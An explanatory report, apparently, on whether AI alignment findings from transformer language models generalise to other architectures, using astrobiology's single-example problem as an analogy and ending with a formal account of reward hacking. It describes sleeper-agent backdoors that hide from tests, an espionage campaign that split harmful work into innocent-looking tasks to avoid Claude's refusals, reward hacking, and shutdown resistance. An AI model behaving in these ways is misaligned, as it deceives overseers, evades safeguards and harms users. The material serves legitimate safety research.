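# How to reason about advanced AI in general from one dominant architecture

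## What is the problem of having only one example?

All known life on Earth descends from a single ancestral form, which biologists call the last universal common ancestor. A bacterium, an oak and a whale store their genes in the same kind of molecule and read them with nearly the same code, because they inherited both from that ancestor. Millions of species therefore amount to only one example for anyone who wants to know what life in general is like, including life on other planets. Astrobiologists, who study the possibility of life elsewhere, call this the N = 1 problem, where N is the sample size. Cleland (2019), in *Challenges for a Universal Theory of Life*, gives two reasons to take it seriously. The first is that a single instance cannot safely support a claim about a whole class. The second is that biochemists have established that life could differ from the familiar kind at the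 molecular level.

The study of AI alignment has a similar gap. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend, and nearly everything researchers know about it in capable systems comes from one kind of program, the transformer language model trained on human-written text. The gap is easiest to document in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed that field and found that researchers had developed and tested its methods mostly on transformers that generate text one word at a time. The survey leaves open whether the field's concepts, tools and findings apply only to transformers or to neural computation more generally.

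A finding is contingent if it holds only because of particular features of the systems studied. It is general if the reasons behind it would also apply to differently built AI, under conditions one can state. We can't tell which kind a finding is by repeating the experiment on more transformers, just as we can't learn whether all life needs DNA by sequencing more beetles.

Cleland writes about life and does not extend her argument to transformers. The analogy is imperfect, mostly in ways that favour the AI researcher. Engineers can build a second example, and sometimes do. Future AI will also probably borrow a good deal from present AI, because many of the same people will be building it, whereas life on another planet may have arisen independently of life on Earth. We may therefore learn more about the next few AI systems from one example than we can learn about life elsewhere from life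 on Earth.

Others have compared advanced AI with astrobiology on the different ground that researchers have no example of either superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every domain) or alien life to examine. The philosopher Nick Bostrom links the two subjects more closely in work on what he calls a "cosmic host", meaning advanced civilisations or other powerful beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. Bostrom suggests that these preferences might amount to norms, and that a superintelligent AI might be better placed than humans to discover and follow them. This suggestion depends on some convergence between minds with very different origins. How well one existing kind of AI represents the other kinds is a separate question, and one that is easier to study because it concerns machines whose internals researchers can examine.

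### How a transformer produces text, and how the alternatives differ

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, a model might have to continue "The keys that the plumber left on the shelf". A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, compares the vector at one position with the vectors at earlier positions, gives each a weight, and mixes in their contents accordingly. The position of "shelf" can therefore draw directly on "keys", seven words back, and ignore the nearer nouns. The second part, a feed-forward network, transforms the vector at each position separately. Every layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the sum at the final position into a probability for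 each token in its vocabulary, and "were" should now be more probable than "was". A separate piece of code picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the procedure again.

Writing of this kind is autoregressive, meaning that each token depends on the ones before it. In symbols, the model breaks the probability of a text into a chain:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

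*Continuous diffusion language models* (Dieleman, 2026) explains why this pairing of architecture and objective has done so well. Every factor in the chain is the same task, predicting a token from the ones before it, so one set of parameters can handle them all. Generation has to go step by step, but training can run in parallel because the network receives the true text and predicts the token at every position at once. This made transformers cheap to scale up on existing hardware, but it gives no particular reason to think that capable AI must be built this way.

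Attention has a price. The model has to keep a record of every earlier position, and the record grows with the text. A state-space model such as Mamba carries a state of fixed size instead and updates it at each token:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

Here xₜ is the incoming token's vector, hₜ is the state, Aₜ controls how much of the old state is kept, and Bₜ controls how much of the new token enters. When the model reaches "shelf", it can no longer access "keys" directly and has only whatever trace of a plural subject the updates preserved. In Mamba, as Barez and colleagues describe it, the update depends on the input, so the network can learn what to keep and what to discard. A hybrid uses attention in some layers for exact look-up and recurrent or state-space layers elsewhere to save memory. All of these designs can still generate text one token at a time.

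Diffusion language models also differ from the standard in the order in which they write. *How to Build a Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, 2026) starts with the simplest version, masked diffusion. In training, the developer hides a random share of the tokens, and the network learns to predict them from the remaining tokens on both sides. To generate text, it starts with all blanks and fills in several at a time until none are left. Such a model could fill in "rusty" at the end of the plumber sentence before filling in "was" or "were". Practical systems add block diffusion, which produces the output a block at a time so that its length can vary, and iterative refinement, which lets the model revise tokens it has already placed. In the continuous versions that Dieleman discusses, the model works on noisy vectors and gradually removes the noise.

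The network that does the guessing in a diffusion language model may be a transformer, as Barez and colleagues point out. A Mamba model that contains no attention can also be autoregressive. Both models are "unlike the standard design", but they share almost none of the features that distinguish them from it.

Mixture-of-experts models are another variant that matters for counting examples. Such a model replaces the single feed-forward network in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. The number of experts per layer ranges from 8 to 256 or more. Attention can stay unchanged, so the model may otherwise be an ordinary transformer.

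### What "one example" bundles together

Today's leading systems share more than an architecture. Most of the other things they share are part of the training recipe, which is everything besides architecture that shapes a model. How people use the model after training is a further factor.

Suppose researchers find a pattern of internal activity that appears whenever a chat model is about to refuse a harmful request, and they train a probe (a simple classifier) to detect it. The finding could depend on any of the factors below.

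| Ingredient | Usual choice today | How the refusal finding might depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Transformer, or a hybrid with attention | The probe reads the residual stream at one position; a recurrent model may hold the information in its state |
| Objective | Predict the next token | The first token of a reply often settles whether it is a refusal; a diffusion model may have no such moment |
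| Data | Text written by people | The model has read countless human refusals, with the reasons people give for them |
| Optimiser, the rule that adjusts the network's parameters | Adam, more recently Muon | Another rule might reach an equally good network that spreads the distinction more widely |
| Fine-tuning | Examples, ratings and reinforcement learning | Without safety training the model may seldom refuse at all |
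| Use as an agent | Tools, memory and many linked calls | Someone can split a harmful job into parts that trigger no refusal |

The row on the objective describes a practical obstacle. Barez and colleagues note that many interpretability studies measure behaviour by the predicted next token, such as "yes" or "no" in answer to a malicious query, and that this measure does not carry over directly to a model that fills in several positions at once. The row on the optimiser is the most speculative of the six.

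The case in the last row has already happened. The essay *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* (2025) cites Anthropic's account of an espionage campaign whose operators broke their attacks into small, innocent-looking tasks and had the company's model Claude carry them out without the full context. Claude still had its training against harmful requests, but the operators had arranged the system so that few of the requests it received looked harmful. The essay therefore distinguishes the model, which takes in tokens and returns probabilities for the next one, from the system, which includes the prompts, the tools and the code that calls the model repeatedly. It adds that alignment training is optional, since a developer can use the same architecture and data and skip that step.

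"Not a transformer" and "not like today's AI" therefore mean different things. A Mamba model that a company trains on the usual web text, fine-tunes in the usual way and sells as a chat assistant is not a transformer, but it differs from today's assistants in only one row of the table. A transformer that learns from scratch by trial and error in a simulated world, without any text, has the standard architecture but a different objective and different data, and anything it knows about people did not come from their writing. If a refusal probe worked on the Mamba assistant, we would know that it still worked after a change of architecture, but not whether the transformer trained in simulation had anything for it to detect.

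### What counts as an alignment finding

From here on, an "alignment finding" means a claim, based on evidence from trained systems, that bears on whether an AI system does what people intend or whether people can notice and correct it when it doesn't. Arguments from first principles about what any intelligent agent would do are not findings in this sense, though findings can support or count against them.

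Such findings concern a model's internals, its behaviour, or the methods used on it. Research on "sleeper agents", which Barez and colleagues discuss, includes all three kinds. Researchers deliberately trained language models to behave well normally and to misbehave when a certain cue appeared. The bad behaviour can stay hidden from standard tests (a finding about behaviour), and it can leave a recognisable signature in the model's activity (a finding about internals). A later team showed that it could detect the behaviour from that activity (a finding about a method).

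Findings about a model's behaviour and findings about its internals need separate treatment because one can hold on a new architecture while the other fails. Two networks can give the same output while running different internal algorithms, a point Barez and colleagues make about the simplified stand-in models that interpretability researchers build. A hybrid might hide a trained-in behaviour just as well as a transformer does but store it somewhere the old probe does not measure. The behavioural finding would then hold, but the probe would fail. Training against bad answers might also work on two architectures for quite different internal reasons, and measuring only the answers would not reveal the difference.

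A finding can also be worded more broadly than its evidence supports. "This probe catches sleeper agents" sounds like a statement about probes and sleeper agents in general, but the evidence comes from a set of language models in which researchers deliberately created the behaviour. Even among transformers, the result may not extend to a model that came to deceive by some other route.

### Which architectures developers use in late 2026

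Until the middle of 2026, it was easy to say that advanced AI had only one dominant architecture, the transformer. Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* compared GPT-2, from 2019, with DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 and noted how similar their structures still were. Developers had changed how the models encoded word positions, how they grouped attention computations and which activation function they used, but had kept the basic structure. ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs* stated that every major open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) at the frontier in 2025 and 2026 was a mixture-of-experts transformer.

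That statement stopped being true in July, when the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) describes it as essentially a production version of the company's earlier Kimi Linear, scaled up from 48 billion parameters to 2.8 trillion. In place of regular attention, it uses a compressed form of attention and Kimi Delta Attention, which, despite its name, works recurrently, carrying earlier text forward in a state of fixed size. Kimi K3 is therefore a hybrid, and it is also a mixture-of-experts model.

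Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is the same model with much more training, according to Kimi. It is also the strongest open-weight model. On December 3, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index on which it scored 337 and the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best closed models had passed 337 only 93 days earlier. A hybrid can evidently come within about three months of the frontier, so the capabilities of these systems do not depend on having attention in every layer.

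Smaller hybrids had been appearing for some time. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* lists Qwen 3.5, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano and IBM's Granite 4 alongside Kimi Linear and Olmo Hybrid. It traces the trend to December 2023, when Mamba and a model called Striped Hyena led people to ask whether full attention was necessary. The older design is still in use. Amazon's Ergo, which leads the American open-weight models with 323 on the same index, is a mixture-of-experts transformer, according to TrustList's software directory entry *Ergo*.

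The most capable closed models are harder to classify because their developers disclose little about how they are built, and some could already be hybrids. The label "transformer" is also less precise than it once was. In *LLMs are complicated now*, Barber (2026) recalls the work that led to Meta's Llama as a clean stack of repeated modules, and contrasts it with current models, which use compressed, sparse, linear and sliding-window attention and route many other parts of the network selectively. Whether a heavily modified transformer counts as a hybrid is partly a matter of convention.

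Diffusion language models are on sale, but none has yet matched the strongest autoregressive models. The American company Inception released Mercury 3 in October 2026. Its chief executive, Stefano Ermon, said it was comparable to Luna and Haiku, the small, cheap models of OpenAI and Anthropic, and far faster, at about 1,000 tokens a second (Hiner, 2026, *Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends AI economics*). Google released a diffusion model, DiffusionGemma, in June (Deutscher, 2026, *Google open-sources speedy DiffusionGemma text diffusion model*). Both companies promote their models mainly for speed.

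Designs that drop attention altogether are rarer and mostly small. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, which listed 102 models as of September, includes xLSTM, a recurrent network with 7 billion parameters, about a four-hundredth of Kimi K3's size. Lorica's *What Comes After Transformers?* (2026) interviews Zuzanna Stamirowska, chief executive of Pathway. The company is pursuing models that reason in latent space, meaning in internal activity rather than written words, and that keep learning from experience. If this worked at scale, it would affect safety as well as architecture, because several current safety methods rely on reading what a model writes while it reasons.

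As of late 2026, every leading model whose design is public still uses attention, though no longer in every layer. The training recipe has changed much less. Kimi K3, Mercury 3 and Ergo all learned from human text, or from text by models that had learned from it, and it is doubtful that models this similar count as more than one example. Most of the interpretability evidence comes from plain transformers, so some of it already needs checking against the best model that outside researchers can download.

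## What can be known about all life from life on Earth?

For nearly two thousand years, most naturalists believed that living things regularly arose from non-living matter. Each kind of creature therefore seemed to be a separate example of life, and it was reasonable to treat a trait found in many kinds as a law of life. *Universal biology*, philosopher Carlos Mariscal's chapter in Steven Dick's collection *The Impact of Discovering Life Beyond Earth* (2015), describes how this changed in the nineteenth century. Louis Pasteur discredited spontaneous generation, and Charles Darwin argued that species descend from earlier species, probably all from one original form. Their work created the N = 1 problem, because all life on Earth now seemed to be a single example.

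The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould wrote in Time's *Will We Figure Out How Life Began?* that scientists need replicates, either from a laboratory or from elsewhere in the universe, to state general principles about life. Mariscal disagrees. He thinks we can often tell how widely a claim applies by asking why it is true, even if every organism we have examined comes from one planet.

### Mariscal's six classes

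Mariscal sorts biological claims by the kind of fact that justifies them. Roughly, each class operates within limits set by the ones above it.

| What the claim rests on | Example | Where to expect it |
|---|---|---|
| Logic and mathematics | As a cell grows, its volume increases faster than its surface | Everywhere |
| Physical and chemical law | All organisms face entropy, the tendency towards disorder | Everywhere |
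| Principles of evolution, including natural selection and random drift | Lasting inheritance needs a digital code | Wherever organisms evolve |
| Initial conditions of the universe or planet | Land animals have legs strong enough for Earth's gravity | On planets that started out similar |
| Historical accident | Cells use this particular genetic code | Among organisms that share the history |
| Current state of the system | A flower depends on one species of beetle for pollination | For as long as that state lasts |

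The gravity and beetle examples are not Mariscal's. He warns that the classes overlap and may not cover everything.

A claim often rests on premises from several classes, and Mariscal's rule is that it applies only as widely as the least general of them. Suppose a biologist explains that insects are small because oxygen diffuses slowly through their air tubes. Diffusion works the same way on every planet, but insects have air tubes because of their ancestry, so the explanation covers only animals that breathe this way. A premise counts only if the explanation depends on it, so adding an irrelevant historical detail doesn't narrow the claim.

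Mariscal then defines universal biology as the study of claims that rest on principles of evolution and do not depend on accidents of Earth's history. The first condition excludes claims that belong to physics, such as "All organisms face entropy," even though they may well be true everywhere. The second condition excludes most of what is in a biology textbook.

His main example compares two claims that hold for almost all known life. One is that organisms use the standard genetic code. Cells read genes three letters at a time, and the 64 possible triplets specify 20 amino acids, the units of proteins. Francis Crick argued in 1968 that species share this code because they inherited it from a common ancestor and could no longer change it. Changing the meaning of a single triplet would alter many proteins at once, and many of those changes would be lethal. Crick's explanation depends on an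 event in Earth's history. With a different start, another code could have become fixed in the same way, so the explanation gives us no reason to expect our code on another planet.

The other claim is that hereditary information is digital, meaning that it consists of distinct symbols. Mariscal compares analogue inheritance to photocopying a poem, then photocopying the photocopy, and so on until specks and smudges make it unreadable. In a simple model, each copy adds random noise of typical size σ, so the noise after n copies has a typical size of σ√n, which grows without limit. A digital copier rounds each mark to the nearest symbol, which removes small errors before the next copy. Suppose the noise must exceed 5σ to turn one symbol into another. After 10,000 copies, an analogue mark has typically drifted by 100σ, while a digital symbol has about a 0.6% chance of ever having changed. This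 argument doesn't rely on anything specific to Earth, so it should apply wherever organisms pass on information for a very large number of generations.

Both claims need some qualification. A few organisms use slightly different codes, though none has a wholly new one. Some inheritance outside the genes looks analogue, so Mariscal takes the second claim to mean that life needs some digital process, though it may have analogue ones too.

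The genetic code may also be less accidental than Crick supposed. In *The laws of life*, Cockell (2017) describes it as apparently optimised, partly to limit the damage from translation errors. Mariscal cites an estimate that 99.97% of possible codes are less robust than ours, but adds that thousands of others would be just as good. It therefore makes sense to split the claim in two. Selection for robustness gives us some reason to expect an error-resistant code elsewhere, but the choice among the thousands of equally good codes still looks like a historical accident. How we classify a claim depends on the best current explanation of it, so new research can move all or part of the claim to a different class.

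### Cleland's zebra and the alchemists' waters

Carol Cleland's objection applies most strongly to this dependence on explanations. In an example that Mariscal discusses, she imagines a scientist trying to work out the essential features of mammals from zebras alone. The scientist might conclude that mammals have stripes and hooves and walk on four legs. Mammary glands, which give mammals their name, might seem unimportant because only half of all zebras have working ones, and studying more zebras would not correct either mistake.

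Her other example concerns the concepts a scientist starts with. Medieval alchemists classified substances as water by what they could dissolve (Seed Magazine, 2007). They called nitric acid "strong water" because it dissolved most metals, and a mixture of nitric and hydrochloric acid "noble water" because it dissolved gold. Ice dissolved nothing, so by this test it was not water. A more careful definition would not have helped the alchemists, because they were classifying substances by their behavior without knowing their composition.

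Cleland and Chyba (2002) argue in *Defining 'Life'* that people who define life today are in the same position. A popular definition describes life as a self-sustained chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution. Mules are a problem for this definition because they are alive but sterile. Some theorists also take seriously the possibility that early cells grew and divided without copying genes exactly. If such cells existed, a theory that starts from Darwinian evolution would leave out some forms of life.

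Cleland, in *The Quest for a Universal Theory of Life*, calls scepticism about universal biology premature and warns that it could fulfil itself by discouraging the search. She thinks biologists are generalising too early and from an unrepresentative sample. Since Aristotle, they have based their theories mainly on plants and animals. Cleland (2013), in *Is a General Theory of Life Possible?*, therefore suggests looking for general principles among single-celled microbes, which are older, tougher and more diverse than plants and animals. This would give biologists a fairer picture of life on Earth, although she accepts that life on Earth would still be only one example.

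Mariscal replies that the zebra example is built on the wrong question. Mammals are a historical group, united only by their common origin, so nobody should expect general reasoning to reveal what they have in common. The zebra scientist could still work out why an animal that runs on open ground has four legs of about equal length, or that sight is an adaptation. She could then reasonably expect similar features in other creatures under similar pressures.

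He also argues that anyone who thinks a pattern in nature is peculiar to Earth has to find a local fact that explains it better than thermodynamics and evolution do. For example, large predators are scarce compared with plants because of the way energy passes along the food chain.

The reply works against the zebra example but less well against the alchemist example, because a scientist who infers that sight is an adaptation already has good theories of light and natural selection, while the alchemists had no comparable theory of matter. Mariscal can only check the premises he knows about. If digital inheritance depended on some unnoticed peculiarity of Earth's chemistry, his rule would give the wrong answer, and following it would not reveal the error. He accepts that universal biology will contain mistakes, and says it differs from other sciences only in difficulty.

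Mariscal's position is strongest for conditional claims, such as "if organisms copy information through noise for millions of generations, they need a digital code". One planet can give us good reason to believe such a claim, but we can't learn from it how often the condition holds, or whether everything we would call alive meets it. Mariscal largely concedes this second point, since he suggests replacing the concept of life with that of adaptive complexity, the kind of organised fit between organisms and their surroundings that evolution produces. Cleland wants to know what life is, and for that question her demand for a second example still stands.

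### Repeated evolution as a natural experiment

Distantly related species on Earth have often evolved similar features separately, which biologists call convergent evolution. If these cases were independent trials, a single planet could provide many.

The debate began with Gould's book *Wonderful Life*, in which he imagined rewinding and replaying the "tape of life". He focused on the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago, when most of the main animal body plans appeared. He argued that no biologist examining those animals could have predicted which would survive later extinctions. Since later history depended on the survivors, he thought a replay would produce a very different living world, almost certainly without humans.

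Simon Conway Morris, who became known for studying the same fossils, reached the opposite view. He holds that natural selection and physical limits leave organisms few workable designs, and that lineages repeatedly evolve them. On this view, according to the magazine Natural History, selection erases most effects of historical accident.

Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, argue that much of the evidence in this debate does not test Gould's claim. In their statement of that claim, an outcome is radically contingent if it depends on events that would be unlikely to recur in the vast majority of alternative histories. Gould could accept a good deal of repetition. He allowed that physics shapes organisms in broad ways, and he expected related species to evolve similar features because they inherited the same machinery for building bodies. Crustaceans,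 for example, have repeatedly turned their front walking legs into feeding limbs using developmental pathways they already shared.

The *Anolis* lizards of the Caribbean show the difficulty. On one island after another, they have evolved the same set of body types for living in different parts of the habitat. Several researchers took this as evidence against Gould, since the islands are isolated from one another. Powell and Mariscal reply that the lizards all began with nearly the same developmental machinery, so they were not isolated in the way that matters. The islands therefore show how *Anolis* lizards tend to evolve, but not whether a replay from the Cambrian would produce lizards at all.

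Counting how many times a trait has evolved on Earth is not enough to show whether life elsewhere would have it. Insects and spiders have evolved to mimic ants more than 70 times, but every case required ants to exist first. Vessels for carrying water have evolved far less often, yet they are better evidence about life on other planets because the physics of moving water is the same everywhere.

Powell and Mariscal judge each case on three features: how detailed the similarity is (specificity), how little it owes to inherited machinery (independence), and how common the necessary conditions are likely to be (scope). The rarest condition limits the scope, much as the least general justification sets the limit in Mariscal's rule.

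They apply this to a prediction by the biologist George McGhee that any large, fast swimmers on Jupiter's moon Europa would look very similar to a porpoise or a shark. Squid, fish and dolphins all have bodies that taper at both ends, which supports predicting a streamlined shape. Dolphins and extinct marine reptiles resemble each other more closely, but that degree of resemblance has appeared only among vertebrates, which share a body plan. McGhee's prediction is safe if it means only that the swimmers would be streamlined, but Gould would have agreed with that.

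Distance on the family tree is a rough guide to whether two cases are independent, because distant relatives usually share less machinery, but some genes have survived almost unchanged across enormous distances. A better test is to disable a shared gene and see whether that affects the feature in question. In sticklebacks from separate glacial lakes, biologists traced the repeated loss of pelvic armour to the switching off of the same gene, so those cases are far from independent. *The genetic foundations of convergent traits* (Allard and Kumar, 2026) reviews the range of possible causes, from identical changes in the DNA to different changes in the same gene. Biologists cannot tell which of these produced a resemblance between two animals from the resemblance alone.

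Powell and Mariscal's best example is the image-forming eye. Camera-like eyes, with a lens in front of a light-sensitive surface, have evolved in vertebrates, molluscs, jellyfish and their relatives, and even some single-celled organisms. A serious objection is that these eyes may not have evolved independently, because a gene called Pax-6 triggers eye formation in animals as different as insects and mammals. Powell and Mariscal reply that Pax-6 starts the process but does not determine how the lens and retina are arranged, and that the common ancestor probably had no complex eye.

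Powell and Mariscal are less sure about light-sensitive cells, which may have originated only once. They therefore conclude only that complex eyes are likely to evolve given many-celled organisms with light-sensitive cells. Most lineages with simple eyespots never developed a lens, but this gives little support to Gould's claim that such outcomes would hardly ever recur across thousands of histories. A few truly independent cases in one history are enough to make that claim doubtful. Powell and Mariscal concede that some hidden shared cause could still explain these cases, and that only life from elsewhere could settle the matter.

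Biologists can rerun short stretches of evolution in the laboratory. In 1988 Richard Lenski divided one population of the bacterium *E. coli* among twelve flasks and let each evolve separately, as Nautilus reports. His team regularly froze samples so that it could restart evolution from any of them. In eleven flasks the cells became larger, while in the twelfth the population split into distinct lineages. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reviews research on how repeatable evolution is and concludes that repeatable outcomes are common if defined broadly, for instance as changes to the same gene rather than the same mutation. But all twelve of Lenski's populations started from one recent ancestor, so the experiment tests how repeatable evolution is from a recent starting point and provides little evidence about a restart from the origin of life.

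### Finding or making a second example

The physicist Paul Davies and the astronomer Charles Lineweaver proposed in 2005 that a second example of life might exist on Earth. If life began here more than once, microbes from another origin could still be living among the familiar ones. Cleland calls this possibility a shadow biosphere.

In a talk summarised by the University of Pittsburgh (2016), Cleland disputed the objection that biologists would already have noticed any microbes unlike known life. Microbes of very different kinds can look alike under a microscope, and the more precise methods search for characteristic DNA, so they would miss an organism that had none. Nobody has found such a microbe. Cleland is right that this is only weak evidence against their existence, but it is not evidence for it either.

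We would learn less from a shadow biosphere than from life on another planet. Comparing it with familiar life would show which familiar features are accidents of ancestry. But both would have arisen on Earth, so by Mariscal's classes the comparison could not separate general principles from the effects of Earth's initial conditions.

The alternative is to make a second example, and work on artificial life attempts this in both chemistry and software. In 2010 researchers produced a bacterial cell that ran on a chemically synthesised genome, but they had closely copied the genome from an existing bacterium. Jack Szostak's group has tried to build simpler cells from RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, inside tiny membrane sacs. *Universal Theory of Life, a debate* (Benner, 2021) describes work towards evolving cells whose genetic molecules differ in structure from DNA. If this work succeeded, biologists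 could see which features of heredity stay the same when the molecule changes.

Evolution can also be studied in software, without chemistry. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* (Solé, Kempes and colleagues, 2024) describes Tierra, a system in which the ecologist Tom Ray released small self-copying programs into a computer's memory. Copying errors produced variation, and the programs competed for memory and processing time. Shorter programs, which copied themselves faster, spread first. Then parasites appeared, which had lost some of their copying instructions and used those of other programs. Programs that resisted parasites followed, as did parasites of the parasites. Nils Barricelli had seen parasites emerge in a much simpler simulation in the 1950s.

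None of these programs inherited anything from a living cell, so they are independent of life on Earth in a way that lizards on neighbouring islands are not. But they do draw on biologists' ideas about life. Ray built copying, variation and competition into Tierra, so we can use it to test claims about what tends to follow once they are present, but not whether life needs them. Cleland and Chyba wrote in 2002 that few things could teach us more about life than making candidate living systems in the laboratory. Cleland is less hopeful in her 2019 book, where she argues that artificial life follows our Earth-centred concepts too closely to reveal truly different forms.

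### Constraints that any living system would face

Solé and colleagues approach the question from the other end, by looking for limits that any living system would have to respect. They begin with the second law of thermodynamics:

ΔS(total) = ΔS(system) + ΔS(environment) > 0

Here S is entropy. An organism that grows or repairs itself lowers its own entropy, so it must raise the entropy of its surroundings by more, usually by releasing heat. The same reasoning leads to the less obvious prediction that metabolism contains cycles. Suppose chemicals keep turning into one another while the amount of each stays constant. Whatever flows into each chemical must then flow out. Since there are only finitely many chemicals, following the flow must eventually lead back to one already visited, which completes a cycle. Living cells do have such cycles, including the citric acid cycle, which releases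 energy from food.

Cycles also occur in hurricanes, which are not alive. A constraint can apply to all life without telling us what is distinctive about it.

Some constraints are universal but leave organisms a great deal of room. The minimum power needed to copy a genome is:

W = k T L ln(n) / t

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature, L the length of the genome, n the number of letters in its alphabet and t the time available. Solé and colleagues give typical bacterial values of 5 million letters and about 1,000 seconds between divisions. At room temperature, with a four-letter alphabet, the minimum comes to roughly 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ watts. A typical bacterium uses about 10⁻¹² watts, more than 30,000 times as much, so this limit tells us very little about how a bacterium lives. The ribosome, the machine in the cell that assembles proteins, comes much closer to the corresponding limit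 for its own task. It uses only ten to a hundred times the minimum energy.

The paper's claim about heredity is more specific: life anywhere should store information in long chains made of several kinds of unit. Different sequences have nearly the same energy, so chemistry does not favour one message over another. A molecular machine can also read a chain by moving along it. Flat sheets could store information too, and chemists have made irregular ones from two of the units found in RNA, but it is hard to see how a cell would reliably read or copy them.

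Solé and colleagues are encouraged by predictions that scientists made before they had the evidence. Nikolai Koltsov proposed in 1927 that heredity depends on giant double-stranded molecules, with each strand serving as a template for copying. John von Neumann worked out that a self-reproducing machine must use its instructions twice, once to build the new machine and once to make a copy for it to carry. Molecular biologists later found that cells do both. These successes show that reasoning from what a system has to do can lead to the right mechanism. However, they were picked from the guesses that turned out well, and they all concern life on Earth.

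Parasites appear throughout nature and in many digital systems with no common ancestry. Ricard Solé told Universe Today, in *Is There a Fundamental Logic to Life?*, that he and his colleagues had some intuitions about why, but no universal theoretical argument yet. By Mariscal's standard, "all life has parasites" is a promising candidate that still lacks a justification.

We already have evidence from outside Earth for some physical claims about life. Cockell argues that life elsewhere will probably use carbon, because carbon forms a far wider range of stable complex molecules than silicon, the closest alternative. Meteorites contain amino acids, sugars and some of the units that make up genes, while nearly all the silicon in them is in minerals and glasses. The meteorites are not samples of life, but they show that carbon chemistry produces life's ingredients without Earth's organisms.

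Even a full list of such constraints would leave much of biology open. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) separates the logic of a living system, the rules that turn its inputs into outputs, from the circuitry of molecules and connections that carries out those rules. It argues that general constraints do not determine the architecture, because many arrangements would satisfy them, though only some would be stable and robust enough to support life. Cockell expects life anywhere to draw energy from electrons and store it by building up charged particles on one side of a membrane, but the particles could vary. Most familiar cells use protons, some use sodium, and he would not be surprised if life elsewhere used something else.

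## What does each alignment finding rest on?

Mariscal's rule, from Dick's collection, is that a claim applies only as widely as its least general justification. The rule can also be used to sort alignment findings, provided his six classes have counterparts in AI. Mariscal wrote only about organisms, so the counterparts in this table are new to this report.

| What the claim rests on | Example | Where to expect it |
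|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | No method of lossless compression shortens every file | Everywhere |
| Limits on computation | A memory of fixed size cannot hold every text word for word | On any physical computer |
| Principles of learning and selection | Training to raise a score also instils unwanted habits that happen to raise it | Wherever training or selection shapes the system |
| Starting data | A chatbot knows the excuses people make for being late | In systems that learned from human text |
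| Accidents of design and descent | A model miscounts the letters in a word because its tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens, hides them | In systems with the same component or the same inherited weights |
| Present circumstances | An overseer can follow a model's reasoning because the model writes it in English | For as long as developers keep it that way |

On this scheme, a finding is general if it depends only on the first three rows. The order of the lower rows matters less than it does in biology. A developer can replace either the tokeniser or the data without changing the other, so when a finding depends on both, it is better to name both than to argue about which is weaker.

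A theorem should be sorted by the claim people draw from it, such as "a trained agent will resist shutdown". The theorem itself is true wherever its conditions hold, so every theorem would go in the top row, however little it had to do with real machines. The claim also requires real agents to meet those conditions, and that is usually its weakest premise.

### Optimising an imperfect proxy

Developers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they train a system on a stand-in, or proxy, such as a game score or the ratings of human judges. Reward hacking occurs when the system raises the proxy at the expense of the real goal. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when a proxy would be immune to it.

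Their setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The agent's policy π gives the probability of each action in each situation, or state, and J(π) is the total reward the policy earns on average. Let J₁ measure the true reward and J₂ the proxy. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

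Moving from π′ to π then raises the proxy score but lowers the true reward. If this is not true of any two policies, the pair of reward functions is unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

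That second proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose, to extend the example, that one policy cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten. The first policy scores 1 under the proxy and the second scores 0.9, but they are worth 1 and 1.9 to the owner.

The paper's main theorem shows that this is the usual situation. Suppose the available policies include an open set, which roughly means some policy together with every slight variation of it. Two reward functions can then be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same score. The reason is geometric. A policy's value is a weighted sum over states s and actions a:

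J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

R is the reward for taking an action in a state, and F is how often the policy takes that action there, with later occasions usually counting for less. Since the sum is linear in F, each reward function is like an even slope over the space of policies. If two slopes face different ways, some direction is uphill on one and downhill on the other, and an open set always has room for a small step in that direction. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't help, because they also contain an open set. The only case in which Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful unhackable proxy always exists is a finite list of policies.

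Real networks fall slightly outside the theorem. For a language model, the states are all the texts it might receive, and ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about 10⁴⁷ of them. A network with a few trillion parameters can't vary its behaviour independently on each one, so the policies it can represent form a thin surface that doesn't contain the open set the theorem requires. Skalse and colleagues leave such cases largely unsolved, but they give two small examples, one that allows an unhackable pair and one that doesn't. For real networks, the theorem is therefore a strong reason to expect hackable proxies, but it doesn't prove that every proxy is hackable.

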